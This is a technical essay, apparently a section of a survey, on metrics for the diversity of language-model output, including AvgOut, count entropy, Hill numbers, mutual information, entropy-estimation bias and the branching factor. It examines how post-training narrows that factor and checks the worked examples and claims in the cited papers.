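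In a larger GPT-2, halving the same numbers raised distinct-2 from 0.30 to 0.36 and left MAUVE almost unchanged, at 0.91 against 0.90. Kobayashi and colleagues think the larger models predict rare words about as accurately as common ones, so promoting the rare ones does less harm. Weakening the numbers too far, especially in the small models, produced more proper nouns, repetition and ungrammatical sentences.

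### Why the averages come from human text

Niu and Bansal used teacher forcing to separate the model's initial bias from the extra bias that builds up when a model takes its own dull output as input. They reported that early experiments supported this choice but gave no figures.

Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, described the same process as a snowball effect. They plotted the probabilities of a dialogue model's chosen tokens for one input sentence, with and without a component that lets the network look back at it. In both cases the model became more confident as the reply went on, and the version without the component began to repeat itself. One sentence is weak evidence, but *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* shows a similar pattern in translation.

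In that 2018 study, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs contained a "translation" that merely copied the source sentence. The trained model gave the first word of a copy a very low probability, about equal to the rate of copying in the data. But after three copied words, it was almost certain to continue copying. Distributions collected along a copied text would therefore make the model seem much more likely to copy than it is when it reads proper translations.

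Teacher forcing also has a drawback, because it measures the model in contexts that people wrote, where ordinary training pushes the average distribution D towards the word frequencies of the corpus. Suppose the network's last layer has an adjustable offset for each token. The slope of the training loss with respect to that offset is the token's average predicted probability minus its frequency in the training text. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the two match. For a model trained this way, D is therefore close to a table of word frequencies and shows almost no difference between the model's bias and the corpus's bias.

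GPT-2 behaves much like this, although its last layer has no separate offset for each token. Kobayashi and colleagues averaged its next-token distributions over 5,000 passages of web text and compared the result with the word frequencies of its training corpus, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.14 for all four sizes of GPT-2, and it rose to 0.83 in the smallest after they removed the numbers that favor common words.

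Much of the dullness in generated text must then come from how a program turns the probabilities into words. In the example from Jiang, Ren and colleagues, a model could give "i" an average probability near 14% as the opening word and still open most replies with it, if "i" is narrowly the most probable word in most contexts and the program always picks the most probable word. In the translation study, which tested this more directly, the researchers replaced chosen words in the training data with one of two substitutes at a fixed rate. When they sampled from the trained model, each substitute appeared at about the right rate, but when they searched for the most probable translation, the more common substitute appeared far too often.

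*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) found a similar result in translation. In most cases, sampled translations were closer to the training data in sentence length, word counts and word order than translations found by searching for high probability.

Decoding explains only part of the lost diversity. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* compared short continuations written by OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families with public training data, with the real continuations in that data. For OLMo, the effective number of distinguishable outputs was 339 for the real text, 297 when the model sampled from its full distribution, and 219 when it always took the most probable token. Across the three families, full sampling still left roughly a quarter to a third of the shortfall seen when the models always took the most probable token. The continuations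 were only two to four tokens long, so these figures may not hold for whole replies.

This makes AvgOut more convincing as a training signal than as a way to compare finished models. Two ordinarily trained models fed the same human replies would have similar averages, even if one gave much duller answers in use. Niu and Bansal call AvgOut a metric, but they compare finished systems using frequency shares, distinct-n, overlap with the technical terms in the human replies, and human ratings, not AvgOut scores.

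### Scoring a single reply

AvgOut also has a version for text that already exists. For a reply of N tokens, the program looks up each token's probability in D, adds these up and divides by the number of different tokens in the reply:

score = 1 − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / (number of different tokens).

In Niu and Bansal's example, a reply has four different tokens whose probabilities in D are 0.05, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. Their average is 0.09, so the score is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

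The score penalizes repetition because it divides the sum by the number of different tokens, not by the length. If the token with probability 0.2 appears twice, the sum rises to 0.56 while the divisor stays at 4, so the score falls from 0.91 to 0.86. The score is 0.46 if that token appears ten times and slightly below zero if it appears twenty times, so the formula has no fixed lower limit. Repeating a rare token lowers the score much less: if the token with probability 0.01 appears three times, the score falls only from 0.910 to 0.905.

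The formula equals 1 minus the ratio of the reply's average P to its distinct-1. The discrete score therefore shares some of distinct-1's bias against long text, since a longer reply has to reuse common words. The effect is usually small. If the average P is 0.02, lowering distinct-1 from 1 to 0.5 lowers the score only from 0.98 to 0.96. But most realistic scores lie close together near 1, so a difference in the second decimal place can matter.

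Unlike distinct-1, this score can distinguish between short replies such as "I don't know" and "Dad was mean". If D comes from a dialogue model, "I don't know" would score lower because its tokens are more common.

### Three uses in training

Niu and Bansal trained dialogue models with AvgOut in three ways. The most direct, MinAvgOut, adds the score for the whole batch to the training objective. The total loss is the ordinary loss minus α(1 − D·D'), with α set to 100. The program treats D as fixed weights, so the network can improve the score only by changing its current distributions. The ordinary loss is still needed because the added term discourages common tokens even where they are correct.

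The next method uses the score as a control label, without directly training the model to change its predictions. Niu and Bansal took it from their 2018 paper *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, which added a special label to the start of the input and multiplied the list of numbers representing that label by the politeness of the reply. After training, they could choose a value between 0 and 1 to get ruder or more polite replies.

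For AvgOut, Niu and Bansal multiplied the label by the diversity score of each human reply, so that the network learned what replies with different scores tend to look like. A user then sets the label to the desired level. Niu and Bansal set it to 0.015, which is odd because ordinary replies score close to 1 under the formula above, and a higher score means more diversity. The label may have used a different scale.

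The third method is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a reward for its own output. The program samples a reply from the model and scores it with the discrete formula. Training then makes the reply more likely if its score is above the running average of earlier scores, and less likely if it is below. This can discourage repetition such as "I don't don't know", which an average of distributions can miss. Niu and Bansal also combined this reward with the loss term.

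They averaged the frequency-share scores described earlier, which are higher for more varied output, over whole sentences, single words, pairs and triples. The average was 0.53 for the base model, 0.73 with the loss term, 0.69 with the control label, 0.65 with the reward and 0.72 with the combination. People preferred all four to the base model. The control label gave the most varied whole sentences, scoring 0.93 against 0.55 for the base model, but it lowered distinct-1 from 0.0074 to 0.0056.

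### Combinations of words, and comparisons between models

AvgOut scores tokens individually, regardless of how a reply combines them. "To be, or not to be" would score badly because all its words are very common. Niu and Bansal acknowledge that the measure penalizes good, unusual combinations of frequent words. Conversely, a stock phrase made of rare words scores well until the model uses it often enough to raise those words' probabilities in D.

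They suggest adding averages for pairs and triples of tokens, but didn't have the resources to try it. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the pairs alone would require 900 million entries. Training on single tokens still helped with longer sequences. With the loss term, the frequency-share score rose from 0.61 to 0.75 for word pairs and from 0.67 to 0.84 for triples, though both remained far below the scores for human replies.

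Only the batch version needs the full next-token distributions of the model it scores. The discrete version needs only D, so it can score any text, including human replies.

In both versions, D belongs to one model at one stage of training. The same reply can score 0.91 against one model's D and 0.95 against another's, and its score can change as training continues. To compare systems, researchers would have to score them all against one fixed D and split text into tokens the same way. The scores would then measure how far each system departs from the average probabilities of the model that supplied D, rather than from its own.

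## How does the averaged distribution differ from entropy?

AvgOut starts from an average of next-token distributions. Researchers usually measure a distribution's spread with entropy, but papers on generated text use that word for three different quantities.

| Quantity | Calculation | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Count entropy | Count the n-grams, then take the entropy of their shares | Finished text |
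| Entropy of the averaged distribution | Average the next-token distributions, then take the entropy | Next-token probabilities in many contexts |
| Average next-token entropy | Take the entropy of each next-token distribution, then average | Next-token probabilities in many contexts |

Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) defined count entropy for dialogue research in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*. They introduced the measure, which they called Ent-n, because distinct-n ignores how often each n-gram occurs. On 2,000 replies to Reddit messages, a version of Li and colleagues' method scored lower than a plain dialogue model on distinct-2 (0.127 against 0.153) but higher on Ent-4 (7.142 against 6.807). Some of that disagreement may come from comparing 2-grams with 4-grams. Han and colleagues report count entropy for single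 tokens alongside distinct-n and EAD.

The entropy of the averaged distribution is used less often. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) uses it to choose the best of several prompt wordings for a task without knowing the right answers.

Average next-token entropy is the usual measure for comparing base and post-trained models. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) generated 64-token completions from both kinds of model with the prompt "Steve is the CEO of a startup company". It computed the entropy of the five most probable tokens at each step, averaged it over each completion and compared the averages for 100 completions. Five tokens can't have an entropy above 1.61 nats, so this understates the spread when hundreds of tokens are plausible. Yang and colleagues keep the most probable tokens up to a total probability of 0.9, and their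 branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, also count ending the text as an option. They add up the entropies along a response instead of averaging them, and show that the expected total equals the entropy of the distribution over whole responses, including their length.

Some papers use "entropy" for yet another quantity. *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (2016) reports a "word entropy" for replies, based on word frequencies in the training corpus. It appears to be the average surprise of a reply's words under those frequencies, so a model that always gave the same reply would score well if that reply were full of rare words. The score for a whole reply is almost exactly the word score times the average length, so it also rewards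 long replies. On the Ubuntu conversations, the proposed model scored higher than an older one per word (7.70 bits against 7.53) but lower per reply (71 against 83) because its replies were shorter.

### AvgOut's score as an effective number of tokens

AvgOut's score for a batch is 1 − D·D', where D is the running average distribution and D' is the average distribution for the current batch. If the average has stopped changing, so that D' equals D, the score becomes 1 − Σp², where p is the average probability of each token. This is the Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two tokens drawn at random from D are different.

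The sum Σp² is the collision probability that Skobelev and colleagues use. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026), an ecology paper, applies it to species and notes that economists call it the Herfindahl index.

Shannon entropy and the Gini–Simpson index both belong to a family of effective numbers, which ecologists call Hill numbers:

D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The order q sets how much weight the common options get. At q = 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is the exponential of Shannon entropy. At q = 2 the formula gives 1/Σp². *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) cites a proof that only the Hill numbers satisfy a list of requirements for a diversity measure, including that it should behave as an effective number of species. The proof comes from Tom Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020).

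The table gives four Hill numbers for two distributions. One is the four-token average from the AvgOut example, and the other has three tokens.

| Order | Meaning | (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of tokens with any probability | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | Exponential of Shannon entropy | 2.97 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 1/Σp² | 2.38 | 2.78 |
| ∞ | 1 / the largest probability | 1.67 | 2.50 |

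Entropy ranks the four-token distribution as more diverse, while AvgOut's score ranks it as less diverse (0.58 against 0.64). Neither ranking is wrong, because the four-token distribution has more options but puts more probability on one of them. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that some ecologists plot diversity against q for this reason, instead of reporting one score. Language researchers have mostly used simpler measures. Of the 188 papers in the survey that measured diversity, 21 used entropy or a related measure such as the Gini–Simpson index, 43 used a ratio such as distinct-n, and 78 counted categories.

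The order matters especially for language, because so many tokens are rare. Suppose ten tokens share a probability of 0.9 equally and an eleventh has the remaining 0.1. The effective number is 11.0 at both order 1 and order 2. If the model instead spreads that 0.1 over 1,000 rare tokens, the order-1 number rises to 21.9, while the order-2 number rises only to 12.3. AvgOut's score goes from 0.909 to 0.919. It mostly measures overuse of common tokens, which suits a measure of dullness, and changes little with the number of rare words a model can use.

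Shannon entropy and the Gini–Simpson index often agree in practice. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that they ranked human and machine writing identically. The ranking depended more on what the paper counted than on the index. Human articles had the highest entropy for grammatical constructions (3.342, against 3.221 to 3.284 for the models), but every model except one had higher entropy than the human articles for lexical types, the grammar's fine-grained categories of words.

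### Does a whole distribution tell more than one number?

Niu and Bansal argue that AvgOut carries more information than entropy because it is a distribution over the vocabulary and entropy is a single value. This is true of D itself. If "is" and "turf" swapped probabilities, the entropy of D would stay the same, but D would show that the model now overuses "turf". D is therefore useful for finding dull tokens and steering a model away from them.

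Scoring a batch reduces the averaged distribution to a single number. If D' equals D, that number doesn't depend on which tokens are likely, because swapping two tokens' probabilities doesn't change Σp². If D' differs from D, the score depends on which tokens the batch favors, so it no longer measures only spread. The batch that put all its probability on one rare token scored 0.90, although its entropy was zero.

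The averaged distribution D contains more information than its own entropy, which one can compute from D. But D doesn't determine the average next-token entropy, because averaging removes the differences between contexts.

### The entropy of the average and the average of the entropies

A simple identity connects the two probability-based entropies:

entropy of the averaged distribution = average next-token entropy + mutual information between context and token.

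Mutual information measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the next token. If p is the next-token distribution in one context and m is the average distribution over all contexts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from m is Σ p log(p/m), which equals −H(p) − Σ p log m. Averaging over contexts turns p into m in the last term, which becomes H(m). The average divergence, which is the mutual information, is therefore H(m) minus the average of H(p). It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives the same distribution in every context.

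Suppose a test has two equally common contexts, and the only possible words are "yes" and "no". System A always outputs "yes" in one context and "no" in the other. System B outputs each word with probability 1/2 in both contexts. System C always outputs "yes" in both.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" in context 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of "yes" in context 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
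| Averaged distribution (yes, no) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Entropy of the averaged distribution | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Average next-token entropy | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have the same averaged distribution, so no score based only on that distribution can separate them, even though A's answers depend on the context and B's don't. Average next-token entropy separates A from B, but it gives A the same score as C, which answers everything with the same word. Telling all three apart requires both the entropy of the averaged distribution and the average next-token entropy.

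The same split applies to AvgOut's score. When D' equals D, 1 − Σp² is the average Gini–Simpson index within contexts plus the average squared distance between each context's distribution and the overall average. This sum is 0 + 0.5 for A and 0.5 + 0 for B. With Shannon entropy, taking exponentials turns the sum into a product of effective numbers, 1 × 2 for A and 2 × 1 for B. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) uses this product to evaluate image and text generators, with a measure that also accounts for the similarity of outputs. It splits total diversity into the part that remains once the prompts are known and the part that comes from the prompts.

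Averaging over contexts can also be an advantage in training. Niu and Bansal compare their method with a loss term that Jiang and de Rijke proposed but did not implement, which rewards high entropy in the model's output distribution. Applied at every position, such a term would push the model to assign a lower probability to "blue" after "The sky is". AvgOut's term doesn't penalize assigning high probability to one token as long as that token differs across contexts, so A gets the same score as B. The ordinary training loss then has to train the model to predict the right word for each context.

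Counting words in a pooled corpus, like averaging the distributions, does not distinguish A from B. If each answers 1,000 prompts, half from each context, both will produce about 500 of each word and get about the same count entropy and distinct-1. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, measured diversity across prompts, with 10,000 prompts per task, because they wanted to study broad patterns in the models' language. Their findings on preference training differed from those of Kirk and colleagues, which they attributed to the different tasks. Measuring across prompts could also contribute, since Kirk and colleagues found the largest fall in diversity within sets of responses to one prompt, which Guo and colleagues did not measure.

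Scores for one context at a time also can't show that a model gives similar replies in different contexts, as *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) points out. The paper therefore groups replies by meaning over the whole test set and computes the entropy of the distribution over those groups.

### Mutual information with the prompt

At the token level, the context includes the words the model has already produced as well as the prompt. A model that answers every message with "I don't know" gives each word a probability of 1, so its average next-token entropy is zero. The distribution averaged over the three positions gives "I", "don't" and "know" a probability of one third each, so its entropy is 1.10. The mutual information is therefore also 1.10, and all of it comes from the position in the sentence, because the reply doesn't depend on the prompt.

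Measuring how much a model's responses depend on the prompt requires applying the identity to whole responses. The mutual information between the prompt S and the response T is H(T) − H(T|S), where H(T) is the entropy of responses pooled over all prompts and H(T|S) is the average entropy of responses to a single prompt. Both terms are zero for the "I don't know" model.

Li and colleagues built their objective on this quantity. Instead of choosing the reply with the highest probability given the message, p(T|S), they chose the reply with the highest value of

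log p(T|S) − λ log p(T),

where p(T) is the probability of the reply regardless of the message and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, this is the logarithm of p(T|S)/p(T), and its average over all message-reply pairs is the mutual information. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.01 as a reply to "How old are you?" and 0.005 overall, while "Twenty-five" has 0.004 and 0.00001. The ratios are 2 and 400, so the specific answer wins even though it is less probable as a reply.

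Subtracting log p(T) penalizes all common sentences, including fluent ones, so the program began to select ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first words of a reply, reasoning that these largely determine the rest and that the grammar tended to fail later. They also rewrote the objective as a weighted sum of log p(T|S) and log p(S|T), which favors replies from which a second model can recover the message. They couldn't calculate p(S|T) until a reply was complete, so they generated a long list of candidates with the ordinary model and then reranked it.

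Both versions choose a single reply to each message, so they make replies more specific but don't make a model's replies to the same question more varied. Zhang and colleagues criticized the approach for conflating informativeness with diversity. A system that rotates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" is diverse but uninformative. Part of the training in their own method raises the mutual information while H(T|S) stays fixed, which is possible only by raising H(T), the diversity of replies across the corpus.

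Mutual information can also be high when there is no diversity within a context. The 2022 paper on choosing prompt wordings picks the wording with the highest mutual information between question and answer, because a good wording should give confident answers that differ from question to question. By that standard, A is the best of the three systems.

The identity can show where to add randomness to get more varied responses to a single prompt. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) has a model first sample a short statement of intent i, then a response r that follows it. The entropy of the response is H(r) = H(i) + H(r|i) − H(i|r), which is the same identity with the intent as the context. Raising the temperature for the intent increases H(i). Raising it for the response increases H(r|i), but also weakens the link between response and intent, which increases the subtracted term, H(i|r). The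 paper therefore uses a higher temperature for the intent than for the response. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) applies the identity to image generators, with rewritten versions of a prompt as the contexts.

### Why count entropy is too low in small samples

Count entropy underestimates the true entropy on average. If someone tosses a fair coin twice, half the time both results are the same and the observed entropy is zero. The other half of the time it is 0.69. The average is 0.35, half the true value. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* that the observed shares are correct on average, but because entropy is concave, random errors in the shares lower the estimate on average.

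A sample of N words also can't have an entropy above log N, even if every word is different. The table shows the expected count entropy for a source that picks at random from 1,000 equally likely words.

| Words drawn | Expected count entropy | Effective number of words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.54 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 6.33 | 564 |
| 10,000 | 6.86 | 950 |
| True value | 6.91 | 1,000 |

Count entropy favors longer text and distinct-1 favors shorter text, so a system that writes more can score higher on Ent-n and lower on distinct-n without choosing words any differently. The simplest precaution is to score the same number of n-grams for every system. Guo and colleagues do this for their version of distinct-n, using 40,000 randomly chosen n-grams per system.

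The bias is worse for longer sequences, because most of them occur only once. In the Reddit test, the human replies had an Ent-4 of 9.566. If the logarithms are natural, this corresponds to about 14,300 equally common four-word sequences, or about seven per reply for the 2,000 replies. A ten-word reply contains seven such sequences, so the human score may be close to the maximum for a test of this size. The true gap between human and machine replies would then be larger than the measured gap.

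The oldest correction, Miller–Madow, adds (K − 1)/2N to the count entropy, where K is the number of possible words and N is the number sampled. In the example, it raises the estimate for 1,000 words from 6.33 to 6.83, close to the true value. For 100 words, it adds 5.0 and gives 9.53, which is far too high. The correction works only when the sample is large compared with the vocabulary.

Arora and colleagues tested this and other corrections on word frequencies from five languages, with samples of 100 to 100,000 words. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives extra weight to words that a small sample would probably miss, did best below about 2,000 words but overestimated entropy in larger samples, where a Bayesian method, NSB, usually did best. Every method except Horvitz–Thompson beat the uncorrected estimate at every sample size. The same problem arises when researchers count ideas instead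 of words. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) groups the claims that models make about a topic by meaning and reports the exponential of the entropy. Its calculation also uses the number of groups that appear only once or twice, which indicates how many the sample missed.

Errors in count entropy also distort mutual information. If a researcher draws two responses from system B in each of many contexts, the pooled count entropy is close to 0.69, but the average within contexts is only 0.35. The estimated mutual information is therefore about 0.35, although the true value is zero. Arora and colleagues found similar inflation when they reran a study of whether nouns of different grammatical gender attract different adjectives. Replacing the uncorrected estimate with NSB reduced the measured association in Spanish from 20.5% of its maximum to 10.5%. Next-token entropy avoids this error at each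 step because the model supplies the probabilities directly, but the average still depends on which contexts the researcher samples.

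## What does the branching factor measure, and why does it disagree with distinct-n?

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the branching factor is the effective number of branches at a typical step. *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon* (Yang and Holtzman, 2025) introduced it to describe how post-training narrows a model's output. A later version, *LLM Probability Concentration*, adds Li as an author and more experiments.

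### From the entropy of a response to a number of branches

Most of the responses a model could produce have almost no chance of appearing. Yang and Holtzman therefore take the entropy H of the distribution over whole responses and use exp(H) as the effective number of responses. They then find the regular tree that would have this many endpoints after N steps, where N is the length of the response. Its number of branches per step is

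B = exp(H)^(1/N) = exp(H/N).

For example, if ten-token responses have an entropy of 6.93 nats, the effective number of responses is about 1,024, or 2^10, so the branching factor is 2.

The expected next-token entropies along a response add up to H, so H/N is their average. Yang and Holtzman sample at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and compute entropy on the trimmed distribution. If "blue" has probability 0.9 and "clear" has 0.1, trimming removes "clear", so the step counts as one option instead of 1.38.

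A model with a branching factor close to 1 doesn't necessarily repeat itself word for word. The factor is about 1.2, for example, if one step in four is an even choice between two tokens and the other steps have only one option. Over 100 tokens, a factor of 1.2 still gives an effective 83 million responses. A model with a factor of 12 would have far more, about 10^108.

### How to estimate it from 50 responses

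Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Yang and Holtzman sample 50 responses to each prompt and calculate the branching factor in three steps:

1. For a short response, they calculate the next-token entropy at every position and average over positions. For a long one, they average the surprise (the negative log-probability) of the tokens the model actually chose.
2. They average these figures over the 50 responses and take the exponential.
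3. They average the resulting branching factors over all prompts in a task.

The paper recommends switching from entropy to surprise somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens. Surprise takes less computation because it needs one probability per position, while entropy needs a sum over the whole vocabulary.

The switch works because entropy is the expected surprise of a token drawn from the distribution. Suppose "blue" has a probability of 0.8 and "clear" has 0.2. The surprise is 0.22 if the model picks "blue" and 1.61 if it picks "clear". Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.50, which is the entropy. The surprise of any single draw here is too high or too low, but the errors cancel over many steps.

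The errors cancel even though each token changes the distributions that follow. Given the text so far, the expected error at the next step is zero, whatever the earlier errors were. Errors at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum grows only in proportion to the length, and the variance of their average shrinks as the response gets longer. If all 20 steps of a response were like the "blue" and "clear" example, the true factor would be 1.65, and an estimate from one response would typically fall between 1.46 and 1.87. With 50 responses, the range would narrow to about 1.62 to 1.68.

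*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proved this result for language models. Shannon's original version assumed a source whose statistics stay the same over time, which is not true of a language model. The paper avoided that assumption by comparing the surprise of a response with the entropies along the same response, instead of with one constant. In text generated by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the average surprise stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy, even when long outputs became repetitive and ungrammatical.

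On text from other sources, Llama's average surprise could be far from its average entropy. It was several standard deviations higher for a magazine article and a text written by a different model. For an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, it was several standard deviations lower, probably because Llama had memorized the book. Researchers can therefore use surprise to estimate a branching factor only on responses sampled from the model itself, with probabilities from the same trimmed distribution.

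### Do small samples underestimate the entropy?

Yang and Holtzman warn that estimates from a finite number of responses understate entropy, so they advise reading branching factors as lower bounds. They sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the estimated entropy kept rising as they went from 4 to 64 responses. They explain that small samples miss rare responses with high entropy.

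However, the estimate is an average over independent responses, so its expected value is the same with 4 responses as with 64. Mudireddy and colleagues show that, for responses of a fixed length, the expected average surprise and the expected average step entropy both equal H/N exactly. Even one response gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the entropy.

The systematic underestimate that Arora and colleagues describe occurs when researchers have to infer probabilities from counts, as in the earlier coin example. If they already know that each side has a probability of 0.5, a single toss gives a surprise of 0.69, which is the coin's entropy. A language model supplies the probabilities of the text it generates, so researchers don't have to infer them from counts.

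Yang and Holtzman are right that a typical small sample can underestimate the mean entropy. Suppose 99% of responses have an average entropy of 0.1 and 1% have an average of 2, so the true mean is 0.119. A set of 4 responses contains none of the rare kind 96% of the time and gives an estimate of 0.1. The other 4% of the time, the estimate is 0.575 or more, which balances the low estimates on average. A set of 64 misses the rare kind only 53% of the time, so in a single run the estimate could easily rise as the sample grows.

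A rising curve would also appear if the researchers had estimated the entropy by counting distinct responses, because the maximum of that estimate rises from 1.39 for 4 responses to 4.16 for 64. Neither explanation implies that the average used for the branching factor is biased downward.

Taking the exponential adds a small bias in the opposite direction, because the function curves upward and magnifies errors above the mean more than errors below it. In the 20-token example, the estimate from one response would be about 0.8% too high on average, and with 50 responses the bias would be negligible. Nucleus trimming does make published branching factors understate the options at each step, because it removes the less likely tokens.

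### What post-training does to the branching factor

Yang and Holtzman compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, news writing, story writing, writing that had to avoid certain words, and continuations of random strings. Post-training typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller. The gap was widest at the start of outputs, where the branching factor fell from about 12 to about 1.2. Post-training had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

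The branching factor usually fell as a response got longer, in both base and post-trained models. It fell even after a prompt of random characters, so the model can't simply have been closing in on an answer. To test whether the model's own earlier output causes the decline, Yang and Holtzman replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued. Post-training seems to set the level of the branching factor and speed up its early decline. Because the branching factor changes with position, models have to be compared at the same positions in the text.

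The size of the gap also depends heavily on sampling settings. In a separate test on science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its post-trained version. A base model at a low temperature can be almost as concentrated as a post-trained one, so a tenfold difference at a temperature of 1 is not a fixed property of the two models.

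Yang and Holtzman use the low branching factor of post-trained models to explain why these models are less sensitive to sampling settings. When they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped trimming, the base Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the post-trained version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The pattern is weaker in smaller models. The accuracy of the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, although its branching factor at the lower temperature was also 1.31.

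They also tested whether the narrow paths already exist in the base model. They had the base Llama-3-70B write responses, with the smaller post-trained Llama-3-8B supplying a word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. This suggests that a few typical opening words, such as "Sure", can steer a base model into predictable text. Part of the drop may come from the experiment's design, though, because the smaller model took over where the base model was least certain.

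### Why distinct-n gives different rankings

Yang and Holtzman correlated the branching factor with distinct-n separately for each model and task. The correlation was strongly positive in some cases, strongly negative in others and absent in the rest, and its sign could change with either the model or the task.

The branching factor and distinct-n can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model always writes the same sentence of 20 different words, and another writes "yes" or "no" 20 times, with even odds each time. The first has a branching factor of 1 and a distinct-1 of 1. The second has a branching factor of 2 and a distinct-1 of about 0.1. Pooling ten responses from each lowers both distinct-1 scores tenfold but doesn't change their order. The measures disagree because distinct-n depends on whether words recur in the text, while the branching factor depends on how many tokens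 the model could have chosen at each step. A fluent, predictable essay can therefore have a varied vocabulary and still have a low branching factor.

Length can also make distinct-n and the branching factor correlate. Longer responses tend to have lower distinct-n scores and often have lower branching factors, so if some prompts in a task draw much longer responses than others, the two scores may fall together even if word choice has nothing to do with the model's certainty. This effect disappears when lengths are similar. A correlation is also harder to detect when a model's branching factor barely varies. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a post-trained model, it stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4, and Yang and Holtzman warn that sampling noise can noticeably affect results in that range.

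They conclude that distinct-n is an unreliable guide to how concentrated a model's distribution is. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that the branching factor measures diversity in a set of responses any better. The lack of correlation between the two measures is equally a reason not to rely on the branching factor alone when the goal is varied text to read.

### Checking the two-distribution example

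Yang and Holtzman argue that the branching factor can also disagree with scores that compare responses to one another. They imagine two next-token distributions. In the first, two near-synonyms each have a probability of 0.5 and lead to nearly identical texts. In the second, one token has a probability of 0.99 and another, with 0.01, leads to a completely different text. The branching factor is 2 for the first and about 1.06 for the second, but Yang and Holtzman say that diversity across responses is low for the first and high for the second.

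The part of the argument about near-synonyms is sound. Nearly every set of ten responses would contain both wordings, but the responses would overlap almost completely, so a score such as Self-BLEU, which rises when responses share word sequences, would correctly show little diversity.

Suppose a model picks one opening token 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and each token is always followed by its own fixed text. Ten responses are then all identical with a probability of 0.99^10, or about 90%, and two responses differ only about 2% of the time. The rare response is very different from the usual one, but most sets of ten don't contain it, so the expected diversity is low.

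The ranking depends on how far apart the texts are. Two responses differ half the time in the first distribution and 2% of the time in the second. The average distance is therefore larger in the second only if its two texts are more than 25 times as far apart as the near-synonyms. If the embedding distance is 0.01 between the near-synonymous texts and 0.8 between the unrelated ones, the averages are 0.005 and 0.016. This reverses the branching factor's order, but both values are far below the 0.11 that Karouzos and colleagues found for one of their least diverse post-trained models. If the near-synonyms are 0.1 apart, as might happen in short replies, the averages are 0.05 and 0.016, and the order matches that of the branching factor.

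A model with a lower branching factor can produce far more varied content than one with a higher branching factor. Suppose one model chooses evenly among eight unrelated stories with its first token, then recites the chosen story for the remaining 199 tokens. Its total entropy is log 8, or 2.08, spread over 200 tokens, so its branching factor is 1.01. Sixteen responses would contain about seven different stories on average. A second model that always tells the same story but picks evenly between two synonyms at every second word has a branching factor of 1.41.

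### Tokens, lengths and the shape of the tree

The synonym example shows that the branching factor doesn't account for meaning. Yang and Holtzman acknowledge this and recommend combining the branching factor with methods that group responses by meaning. Cheng and colleagues found that, after controlling for length, task and prompt, the link between entropy per token and diversity of meaning was nearly three times as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models. A difference in branching factor is therefore a better sign of a difference in content when the responses come from a post-trained model than when they come from a base model.

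The branching factor also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens should give a larger branching factor, because they spread the same entropy over fewer steps. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two words. If each word is one token, the branching factor is 2. If each word is two tokens and the first token determines the word, the same entropy is spread over two steps and the branching factor is about 1.41. Yang and Holtzman write the opposite, that longer tokens tend to give a smaller branching factor.

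For comparisons across model families, Yang and Holtzman divide the base model's branching factor by that of its post-trained version. They call this ratio independent of the tokenizer, but it can still change with the number of tokens per word. If the base model chooses among four equally likely words and the post-trained one between two, the factors are 4 and 2 with one token per word, a ratio of 2. With two tokens per word, they are 2 and 1.41, a ratio of 1.41. The ratio of the average entropies is 2 in both cases, so comparing those would be safer.

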